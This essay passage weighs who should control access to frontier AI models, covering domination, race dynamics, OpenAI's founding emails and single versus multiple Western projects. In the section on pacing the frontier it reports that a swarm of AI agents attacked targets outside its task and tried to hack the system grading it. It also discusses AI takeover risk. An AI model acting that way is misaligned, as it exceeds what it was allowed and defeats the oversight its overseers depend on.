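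Elizabeth Anderson applies a related idea to companies in *Private Government* (2017). She argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and that it is private when the people under it have no say in how it works. Many American employers fit this description, because they can dismiss staff for what they say or do outside work. She argues that workers' freedom to resign doesn't change this, just as Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate.

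Anderson is writing about employees, and most customers of an AI company are much freer than employees are. They can usually leave easily, and the company has no authority over the rest of their lives. Her argument applies best to a business that cannot operate without a particular model, because the model's supplier can set rules for the business's work and enforce them by threatening to close its account.

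Suppose one company has the only model that can find serious flaws in hospital software. It admits every hospital that applies, charges very little, explains its decisions and corrects its mistakes within an hour. None of the harms described above occurs. Pettit would still say the hospitals are dominated, because all of this depends on the goodwill of whoever runs the company. A hospital director who disliked something the company did would have good reason to keep quiet.

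Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely the powerful party is to interfere. If the chance that the company will ever turn a hospital away is negligible, they would say, the hospital has lost very little freedom. This seems right about how much harm to expect, but the chance rarely stays negligible for long. It can rise when a chief executive leaves, investors want higher profits, or a government issues orders, and the hospital can do little about any of these.

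Under Pettit's argument, a competitor with an equally good model, a contract that a court would enforce, or an independent body with the power to overrule a refusal would free the hospitals from dependence on the company's goodwill. The company would not have to give its model away. The argument also applies to the state, because officials who make decisions by secret criteria have the same kind of unchecked power as a company that does so. RUSI describes an American executive order that gives the government an early look at certain models, and a classified threshold determines which ones.

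These arguments make a good case that gatekeeping can be unjust, but not that it is a catastrophic risk. If Pettit is right, the injustice already affects every customer who has no good alternative, even if a corporate coup never happens. But losing an account, or waiting two months for a better model, is far less serious than a pandemic or a dictatorship.

Howard also makes a larger claim, that the gap between people with full access to AI and everyone else could destroy society, because large differences in power have led to violence and subjugation in the past. His examples are too general to show that restricted access would create a gap that big. Gatekeeping would be catastrophic in itself only if a company's power became entrenched, and the argument then depends on the steps that Cotra and Davidson describe. The everyday harms better support the weaker claim that gatekeeping makes other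 dangers worse.

### Four conditions for a threat to rights

Marciniak, who works at a physics institute in Gdańsk, offers a more practical test in his review of research on AI and human rights in the European Union. He argues that a private company's decisions pose the greatest risk to people's rights when four conditions hold together:

- The service is important to economic or social life.
- The provider is hard to replace.
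- The provider makes its decisions in a way outsiders cannot see.
- The people affected have no effective means of review.

This is a framework, and Marciniak does not measure how often the conditions occur together. The framework has the advantage of not treating a company's size as wrong in itself.

A company that sells a frontier model to the general public meets some of the conditions. Anthropic said Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people when it switched the model off. Most of them could manage without it for a few weeks, though a software company might struggle. For many kinds of work, users can switch fairly easily to Gemini or Kimi K3. Marciniak warns that they can have less choice than it appears, since competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chipmaker, and moving data and retraining staff is expensive. The company publishes its general rules, but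 Belo's experience suggests that a customer may not learn how the company applied them. The company does worst on review, because it hears appeals itself and a lawsuit would take far longer than most businesses could wait.

A restricted model comes much closer to meeting all four conditions. In the spring of 2026, a bank outside Anthropic's programme urgently needed to find the flaws that Mythos could find, and OpenAI's nearest equivalent was also restricted. RUSI says companies were setting their access rules ad hoc, and asks what recourse was open to anyone denied access. The test therefore picks out the same cases as Pettit's argument, those in which one supplier has something people badly need and nobody else will sell it to them.

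### Countries that could lose access

Leicht thinks whole countries could end up in the bank's position. In *Cut Off*, published in May 2026, he predicted that access to the best models would become scarce and selective. He expected developers to hold back models that could help criminals, and to screen customers more strictly so that competitors can't catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

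A shortage of computing power adds to the problem. An extra copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, but every answer from a frontier model uses chips that could have served another customer. A foreign buyer therefore has less bargaining power than software buyers are used to. Leicht also expected the US government to help decide who gets access, first for security reasons and later to get its way in unrelated disputes, such as those over trade.

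The June order came a month later. Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) calls its effect on America's allies "collateral damage", because officials were dealing with a domestic cybersecurity problem and gave other countries no serious thought. Politicians as different as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined calls for Europe to have its own AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

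Leicht thinks countries without a frontier developer could do badly even if AI is perfectly safe. Foreign criminals could use it against them and foreign firms could use it to undercut local ones, but these countries would get a small share of the gains and have no say in how the technology developed. They might still grow richer while falling steadily behind.

He told the interviewer Tom Reed that a delay matters more in some fields than in others (Reed). If a new material takes two years to reach production anyway, hearing about it a few months late hardly matters. A delay matters much more in cyber defence or financial trading, where one side's AI competes directly against the other's. It would also matter more in manufacturing if AI made factories much faster at turning ideas into products.

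He would prefer allied countries to offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access. If a company broke the agreement, its expensive data centre would lose power. As a last resort, a group of democracies could build their own frontier model, though he doubts that they will. He estimates that it would cost $500 billion over four years.

Other evidence suggests a complete cut-off is less likely than he fears. Leicht writes that Chinese companies seem to be giving up open release, but Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026. Any country with enough hardware can now keep a copy that neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off. Kimi K3 may not be the best model available, but having it limits how far behind a country can fall.

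The threat Leicht describes also comes at least as much from the US government as from private companies. Moving the decision from Anthropic to American officials would not help a French hospital, which has no say in either. Leicht's argument is a good one against depending on a single foreign supplier, but it does not show that private control is worse than public control.

### Why a seller may refuse

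Defenders of gatekeeping answer that anyone who sells something dangerous has to choose their customers. A company that sells explosives checks who is buying them, and people don't consider it tyranny when the company turns a stranger away. RUSI criticises how AI companies manage access but agrees there are reasonable arguments for restricting it. A company can vet experts, control the environment in which they use a model and give the ones it trusts a version with fewer safeguards.

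Publishing the weights gives up that choice permanently. Amodei made this objection in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic. He said the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But it is very hard to put safeguards on a published model or monitor its use, and signatories of the open-weights letter concede that the developer no longer controls a model once it is published.

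Amodei disagrees mainly with their belief that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting the public would take years even if all went well. He would rather test every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed, than assume which side it would help more.

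This is a strong reason to be cautious, because a company can later admit a customer it wrongly refused but can never recall a model it should not have published. Refusals can also do permanent damage, though, for example if criminals steal a hospital's records while it waits for access. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* observes that Anthropic made a similar point when it faced a government restriction. In June it objected that other models on the market had the capability that worried the government, and about 100 cybersecurity leaders complained that the order took the best models away from defenders. Anthropic's position was consistent, because it wanted to keep selling access to a model it controlled, which is much less than publishing the weights. But the episode shows that restrictions sometimes mainly affect the people who obey them.

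The comparison with explosives also does not justify letting the seller make all the rules, since governments regulate who may buy explosives. A product's danger explains why someone should be able to refuse a buyer, but not why the seller alone should write the criteria, keep some of them secret and hear the appeals. Outside control can go wrong too. If Anthropic's account of the June order is accurate, officials cut off every foreign user over a minor finding and gave no specific details in their letter.

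A company could meet most of the critics' demands while keeping its weights private. It could publish its criteria, let an independent body hear appeals, and give universities and outside testers access on fixed terms. None of that would fully protect customers such as hospitals from a cut-off, because they can be sure of keeping a model only if the weights are on their own machines. Amodei and the letter's signatories agree that customers should be able to have the weights of a harmless model. They disagree about models that could help someone carry out a serious attack, because nobody could take a copy back from a criminal either.

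## The view that a careful leader makes everyone safer

People who would rather have a company restrict access to a dangerous model than let a criminal download it still have to say which company should control it. Defenders of a careful leader think this choice matters a great deal, because if the most cautious developer stood aside, the others would carry on without it.

Anthropic justifies its own existence in this way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, accepts that Anthropic is building what it thinks might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this a "calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others.

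### How the argument works

The full argument has four premises:

- Somebody will build transformative AI whether or not any particular company takes part.
- Some developers take much more care than others.
- The leading developer has unusual influence over industry norms, the law and the first decisions about dangerous capabilities.
- A lead gives a developer time for safety work.

If all of these are true, a careful developer should try to be at the front.

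The belief that AI is coming anyway rests largely on how predictably it improves. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that several of its founders had worked out scaling laws in 2019, which showed that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Progress therefore depends less on rare insights than on money and chips, so when one company drops out, its rivals still know what to do next.

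Amodei calls the influence a careful company can have on its industry a "race to the top". He contrasts it with a "race to the bottom", in which companies hurry to release products without minding the risks (Fortune, 2025). In a race to the top, once one company adopts a safety practice, customers, staff and regulators can ask its rivals why they haven't. His main example is the responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter security and release rules as a model's abilities become more dangerous. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first to publish one and that the other companies followed within months.

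The timing fits his account but doesn't prove that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were copying. The commentator Philipp Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that they may have developed their similar frameworks in parallel.

This kind of influence also depends on commercial success. A small laboratory could publish an excellent safety policy without rivals feeling any pressure to respond. Governments can also more easily require a practice that a leading company already follows at a profit. Askell and colleagues treat Anthropic's commercial success as central to its mission, partly because it gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

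The leader also has to make some decisions before any law or custom covers them. Once Anthropic knew how good Mythos Preview was at breaking into software, it could have sold the model to everyone, restricted it or kept it to itself. A company less worried about misuse might have put it on general sale that week.

One company's restraint may not achieve much, however. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back for safety research. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company was not sure it wanted to start a race, and that he thought waiting had cost it commercially. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic was once willing to give up money for safety. It also supports the premise that if one company waits, another will go ahead, and it counts against the hope that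 rivals will follow a cautious company's example.

### What a developer can do with a lead

Anthropic argues that safety researchers need to work on the largest models because some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods don't work at all on small models. It adds that researchers have to see how their methods hold up as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only tests on them can produce convincing evidence of the danger.

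These are reasons to be near the front, but not necessarily first. A company in third place, a few months behind, can study almost the same models. Outside researchers could also do much of this work if they had the weights, and with Kimi K3 they now have an open model close to the best.

Being first matters mainly because it gives a company time. A developer six months ahead can test a new model for three months and still release it before anyone else, while one with a rival a week behind would lose its place by doing the same.

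In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing AI development made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. In his view, studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it for safety research.

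Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been speeding up AI research across the industry. And in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computers.

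The value of a careful leader also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, and in 2023 Anthropic considered a range of possibilities. If safety is easy, almost any developer will achieve it, and it matters little who leads. If it is difficult but achievable, a careful leader could determine whether AI is made safe. If it is impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and a careful developer can help most by gathering evidence of this and sounding the alarm. Anthropic warned that the impossible case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems existed, so a leader could keep building in good faith for too long.

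### Why a careful leader would limit access

The argument so far is mostly about who should build the best models, rather than who should be able to use them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a reason for keeping the number of users small.

Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anybody could make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Most people would never use one, but with millions of people able to make one, some would destroy cities out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or as part of an extortion plot. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

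Suppose one person in a million would use a certain tool to cause mass harm. If 10,000 people have the tool, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them would use it that way. If 100 million people have it, about a hundred would.

The danger depends on both how easy and how destructive each use is. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. He thinks civilisation would probably survive if such a team could produce only one small nuclear device, but would probably be destroyed within a few years if it could produce a germ that kills billions, because only one team would have to succeed.

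For biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored providers could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. An AI company that keeps a model's weights, screens its customers and refuses some requests has much the same arrangement. If future models could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, that would be a strong argument for restricted release.

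Bostrom's argument is still limited. He leaves open whether any technology of this kind can be discovered, and he describes restrictions on access as partial protection. They would not help with another danger he describes, in which a technology gives powerful actors a strong incentive to cause mass harm themselves. An example is a nuclear war in which whichever side strikes first escapes almost unharmed. A handful of users is enough to cause such a catastrophe. His argument also gives no reason why a private company should be the one to choose the users. And a company's restrictions keep dangerous abilities from the public only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model, so the company needs either a lead or rivals that impose similar limits.

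### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model of a race to build powerful AI to calculate how much safety a lead allows. Each team has a capability (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds AI first.

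The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its enmity if another team wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Enmity is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

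Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount *d*. Let the leader's safety level be *s* and the second team's enmity *e*. To overtake, the second team has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety level to just below *s* − *d*. It would then win, and its average payoff would be about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its average payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). It gains nothing by overtaking as long as

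*s* − *d* ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, because it too would lose everything in a disaster. It therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1.

| Leader's advantage (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
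| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

An advantage of 1 equals the most a team could gain by dropping every precaution. With an enmity of 1, raising the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.6 halves the chance of disaster. Reducing enmity also helps. With an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the second team could overtake the leader only by cutting its safety level to 0.2. Its average payoff would then be 0.2, the same as it gets by losing (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try.

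These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. But they make the premise about time more precise, because the size of its advantage limits how careful the leader can be.

### More teams and more information

Adding teams makes disaster more likely when everyone's capability is public, because the top two teams tend to be closer together in a larger field. The same is true when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Adding teams can make disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge in most situations.

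Information can also make the race more dangerous. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 2 and every team has an enmity of 1. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, would take full precautions, and the formulas give a 0% chance of disaster. The chance rises to 33% if each team learns its own capability, and to 42% if everyone's is public. For five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. A team that doesn't know how capable it is can't tell whether skipping precautions would change the result, but it knows that it would bear the extra risk if it won. AI companies publish benchmark scores with each release, so they usually have a fair idea of how they compare with their rivals.

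### What the model leaves out

The model is better evidence that a leader with a large advantage makes everyone safer than that a careful leader does. Its teams all have the same values, and the leader's safety level depends only on its advantage and the second team's enmity, so the result would be the same whichever team led.

A leader that cared only about preventing disaster might even do better to lose. In the model, when two teams have an enmity of 1 and the leader has an advantage of 0.2, the chance of disaster is normally 80%. If the leader took full precautions regardless, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be only about 20%. The risk falls because the other team also wants to avoid disaster and cuts its precautions no further than it must to win. People who want a careful company in front believe that real rivals are more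 reckless than that, which may be true, but the model provides no evidence for it.

The model also has no term for a winner that abuses its victory. If a team builds AI that works perfectly and uses it to rule everybody else, this counts as a success in the model. Enmity comes closest, since it could include the losers' fear of what the winner might do, but people outside the race have no payoffs. A single team too far ahead to catch would look ideal in the model, but Cotra fears such a company.

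Enmity also links this danger to the risk of accidents. If rivals expect the leader to cut them off or keep its best models to itself, losing will matter more to them, and they will take greater risks to avoid it. The leader then has to reduce its precautions to stay ahead. A gatekeeper could therefore make accidents more likely by frightening its competitors, even if it meant them no harm.

### Whether AI is coming anyway

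The claim that somebody will build the technology anyway can help make itself true. *OpenAI Email Archives* (Habryka, 2024), a collection of messages disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, begins with a May 2015 email from Sam Altman to Musk. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first.

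OpenAI grew out of this exchange and released ChatGPT seven years later. If several capable groups reason as Altman did, each joins the race because it expects the others to, and the technology arrives sooner than if they had all stayed out. One reader of the archive suggested a simpler rule, which was to accept that AI will come but not to hasten it.

Even if somebody was bound to build powerful AI eventually, it might have taken longer without the work of careful developers. Anthropic's founders helped to discover scaling laws and led the training of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. If a careful team's work brought dangerous models forward by two years, it lost as much time as Amodei now hopes to gain by slowing down.

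Nobody knows how much these teams sped up progress. In a 2017 email, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, argued that researchers would find the right algorithms once they had enough computing power. If so, one team's absence might have delayed progress by only a few months. But the supply of computing power depended partly on these teams, because investors paid for much of it after companies like OpenAI showed them what it could do.

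Fear of a worse rival can also outlast the rival. Bostrom notes that many Manhattan Project scientists had justified their work on the first atomic bomb by the danger that Nazi Germany would build one first, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. The project also worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and its physicists calculated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1% chance that it would, and needed ten years to be sure. He thinks they would have wanted the world to wait, but might have gone ahead because Hitler might not wait. Even people who took the danger very seriously could have ended up risking everyone's lives.

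Anthropic's position is now more qualified than Altman's was in 2015. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, it said that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable and that an effective slowdown in AI development would probably be good. But it warned that a slowdown that let the "least cautious actors" catch up could make everyone less safe. If one company paused alone, another would take the lead. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did too and everyone could verify it.

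An agreement to stop would be hard to verify. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, the computers it uses have many ordinary uses, and anyone who continued in secret could take the lead. On this account, powerful AI will arrive anyway only if companies and governments fail to stop together. That is easier to defend than the claim that nothing can stop it, and it implies that a careful leader should also help bring about an agreement.

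Amodei's September plan has three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Next, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe, but they could keep training them.

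Critics doubted that Anthropic meant what it said in June. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, who accused the company of warning that AI could end humanity and then racing ahead anyway. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said that Anthropic did not plan to pause and that it had its coming share sale in mind.

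Anthropic's conditional promise to pause is weak evidence of care because it requires nothing of the company until its competitors agree. The commitment on evaluators is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone else acting first. A company can warn about the race while taking part in it without being hypocritical if stopping alone would make things worse, but a careless company could give the same excuse.

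### Every careful company is one more racer

OpenAI's founders feared Google more than any other company, and Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly so that Google would not control the most powerful AI alone. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 message in which Musk said that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

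Within two years, the founders were afraid of one another. OpenAI needed billions of dollars, so they discussed turning it into a business. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and initial control of the company. On September 20, 2017, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman told him by email that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. They reminded him that OpenAI was meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", a danger he had seen in Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

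OpenAI (2024) published the email in full while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it had an interest in making him look bad. But the senders also criticised Altman, saying they had not been able to fully trust his judgement and did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* notes that Altman eventually got the job.

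Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Amodei and several colleagues, who had come to distrust OpenAI's leadership, left to found Anthropic in 2021. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Fear of what one developer might do had helped create OpenAI and these three companies.

Armstrong and colleagues would expect another entrant to increase the danger in a race where everyone's capability is public. A careful entrant can reduce the risk by winning, but it can also increase it by making everyone hurry. Suppose a careless developer with no competitors has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one has a 10% chance. If the careful company joins the race and each is equally likely to win, the overall risk falls to 15%, as long as neither changes its behaviour. If competition raises each company's risk by half, the overall risk becomes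 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. With these invented figures, its entry does more harm than good if the race raises each company's risk by more than a third.

*Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* said in 2023 that the company must make every effort to keep its own safety research from speeding up the release of dangerous technology. A sympathetic reader who replied accepted much of its reasoning. Their main disagreements were about how much the company would speed up the race and how bad that would be, and three years later there is still no good measurement of either.

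Supporters of the race to the top hope that another competitor will also raise everyone's standards. Dubach objects that to have this effect, Anthropic has to keep up with the frontier of a technology it calls dangerous, so its strategy relies on rivals copying its precautions rather than on its own willingness to slow down. He also thinks rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for their revenue. That doesn't always follow, since companies often copy successful competitors, but they will copy what brings in customers before anything that only costs money.

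Jeremy Howard, a critic of AI licensing, doesn't want to slow AI down, but he thinks a leader that did could do so by holding itself back. In a June 2026 post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he suggests that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else should be able to. He says the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, which is wrong because a rival could use the best model to build a better one and become the new leader. His rule would still make it hard for any company to get far ahead, and he is right that Anthropic does the opposite when it uses its best model for research and limits how much competitors can do with it.

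Davidson argues that separate developers can check one another's models, so people who mainly fear a seizure of power may welcome more competitors. A new competitor can make a coup less likely and an accident more likely. Anyone deciding whether Anthropic's founders were right to start another company has to judge which effect was larger.

### Deciding which company is the careful one

Any developer can claim to be the careful one. In June 2015, Altman proposed that safety should be a "first-class requirement" at the organisation that became OpenAI. In January 2018, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was unwilling to destroy the world in a close race, and that he believed it alone was on course to solve safety, at least in broad outline, within three years. Three years later, some of his former colleagues were founding Anthropic because they no longer trusted OpenAI to be careful enough.

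They may well have been right, but their decision is also a reason not to take Anthropic's word about itself. Sutskever and Brockman had worked closely with Musk and Altman for nearly two years and still did not know what either of them really wanted. They also admitted that the prospect of making money had influenced their own decisions. Outsiders judging the leaders of an AI company have much less information.

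A defender can reply that outsiders can compare what companies do, so they don't have to judge anyone's character. Embedded evaluators from a group such as METR, which tests AI models, could see whether a company follows its own safety rules and reports its accidents. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. If every frontier developer admitted these evaluators, the public would have a much better idea of which companies take precautions.

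A company can be very careful about accidents and still be quite willing to use its power over others. It might test every model for months, guard the weights well and then keep the best version for its own business. The careful-leader argument relies mostly on caution about what AI might do, while critics of gatekeeping worry about the company's own conduct. A good record on preventing accidents is only weak evidence of how a company will use its power.

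Sutskever and Brockman suggested a better answer when they turned Musk down. They said it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose, when they could create a different one. They did not claim to know that he would. Musk had told them that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI.

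The same reasoning applies to a company with excellent intentions, which can follow it without necessarily losing its lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take more precautions when its rivals have less to fear from losing. If outside limits convinced rivals that a careful leader could not use its victory against them, they would have less reason to take risks to stop it from winning.

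## The view that no single company or government should decide

Some people think that letting a government decide who gets access, instead of a company, would only change who has too much power. They accept that certain models are too dangerous to be available to everyone, but they want several companies, agencies and courts to share control over access so that none of them can abuse it alone.

Amodei takes this position in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He says that companies have captured states before, and that a government with an automated army could make its own power permanent.

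Officials can also do a lot of damage without wanting to dominate anyone. The June order against Anthropic's models is an example. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts the worldwide shutdown at 18 days.

### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also worked on the coups report, ask in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) what would change if the United States and its allies merged their efforts to build AGI into one project, closely tied to the American government. They consider the effects on racing, power and security against theft.

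A merged project would have no Western rival to beat, so it would have less reason to neglect safety. But the gain might be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow a race between separate companies without merging them. Rivalry can also encourage companies to compete on safety, for example by looking for faults in one another's systems.

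The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips could speed up American AI, which might make it safer, because a bigger lead would leave more time to pause when models became dangerous. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A large official project could also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find a pause politically difficult, however far ahead it was.

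Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that merging would concentrate power. A merged project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would not need to sell its best models to keep up with rivals, so the rest of the world would probably get worse AI, later and at a higher price. It would also be closer to the government than several companies could be, if only because one president would have to deal with all of them.

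The law could reduce these problems by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the people running the project could later abandon these rules. As a monopoly, the project could then stop offering good models to the public without losing customers to a competitor.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and foreign spies might attack it harder and sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. The government could instead require every developer to have strong security, or provide it.

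Hadshar and Davidson tentatively think that merging Western AI projects into one would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They say no one should be very confident of the opposite. Their reasoning about power seems sound, though one part of it has weakened since 2024. Moonshot has now published a model close to the best American ones, so a single Western project would not be the world's only source of good AI unless it pulled well ahead.

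### The case for one public project

One argument for a single public project is that voters can remove a government but have no say over who runs Anthropic or Google. If a few people will control access to the best models anyway, it may be better for them to answer to an electorate.

The case for merging AI projects is much stronger for people who expect AI to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and they acknowledge that the balance might change if this danger were large enough. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but add five percentage points to the chance of a dictatorship, and suppose the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 10% would oppose the merger, because it would lower that chance by only two points. Someone who puts it at 50% would support the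 merger, because it would lower that chance by ten. These figures are invented, but they show how two people could agree about what a merger would do and still disagree about whether to have one.

Security could also justify a single government project. If models could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, and only such a project could protect the weights from theft, the danger of several poorly guarded copies might outweigh the danger of a monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson don't see why the government couldn't protect several companies, but they add that they aren't security experts.

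Other supporters think a single project is inevitable because training costs keep rising and governments will want control of a technology with military uses. They conclude that people should start designing a good one now. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two companies could each build it, split the revenue and still make a profit. A government can also work closely with several companies without merging them, as it does with defence contractors.

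Unlike an American project, an international one could end the most dangerous race, if China joined, and give a share in the decision to countries such as France, which have no say in what Anthropic or Washington decides. But the nearest precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should control the dangerous parts of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union would not accept the terms while the Americans kept their bombs. An AI agreement would face similar suspicion, and hidden computers are harder to find than uranium plants. If the project succeeded, nobody outside it would have the expertise to check it.

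Amodei prefers a looser coalition of democracies, which would share chips and coordinate safety rules while each country kept authority over its own affairs. This would preserve several centres of power but would not end the race, because members would also try to keep advanced chips from their adversaries.

There are also intermediate designs. Forethought describes a central project that would only train the basic models and test them for safety, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. In another design, several companies could build AI but would need a central body's approval before training anything much more capable. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several. If they are right, the main task is to design checks that hold even when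 somebody has a strong reason to break them.

### Making the leader sell what it uses

Cotra fears that a company could keep its best AI for itself, so she would require AI companies to sell to anyone whatever models they use internally. Rivals could use the leader's model in their own research, so any speed-up would reach them at about the same time. Auditors and governments could use the model to defend themselves.

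A third party would have to verify that the company wasn't hiding a better model. The company might also technically comply but charge a price that nobody would pay. Even at a fair price, a customer who can afford a thousand copies of a model couldn't compete with an owner who runs a million, so the rule would reduce the leader's advantage in quality but not in computing power.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest two related rules. The leading AGI project would have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best one. It would also have to sell other AGI projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the "effective" computation used for its best. Effective computation counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, so a developer that learns to train twice as efficiently doubles its effective computation with the same chips.

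The second rule is clever because it limits the gap that Cotra expects to grow. If the leader's effective computation rises tenfold every year, a rival that buys the weights is never more than about a year behind. If AI speeds up research so much that the same increase takes a month, the gap in capability stays the same, but the rival is never more than about a month behind. However, effective computation is an estimate, and a company could understate it. Each sale would also give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

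### Training AI to put the law first

Cotra also proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Internal controls would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do something different.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a fuller version of this idea by O'Keefe and colleagues. They start from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee who commits a crime on the boss's orders has still broken the law, which makes it harder for bosses to profit from crimes by delegating them. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to refuse illegal acts too, even when those acts would benefit the people they work for. An AI workforce would then refuse to help executives carry out a coup.

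A very capable system might obey every law and still do great harm. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI with knowledge of all the world's laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally" would find new loopholes, including some that no human would notice. The same could happen with an AI told to seek as much political influence as the law allows.

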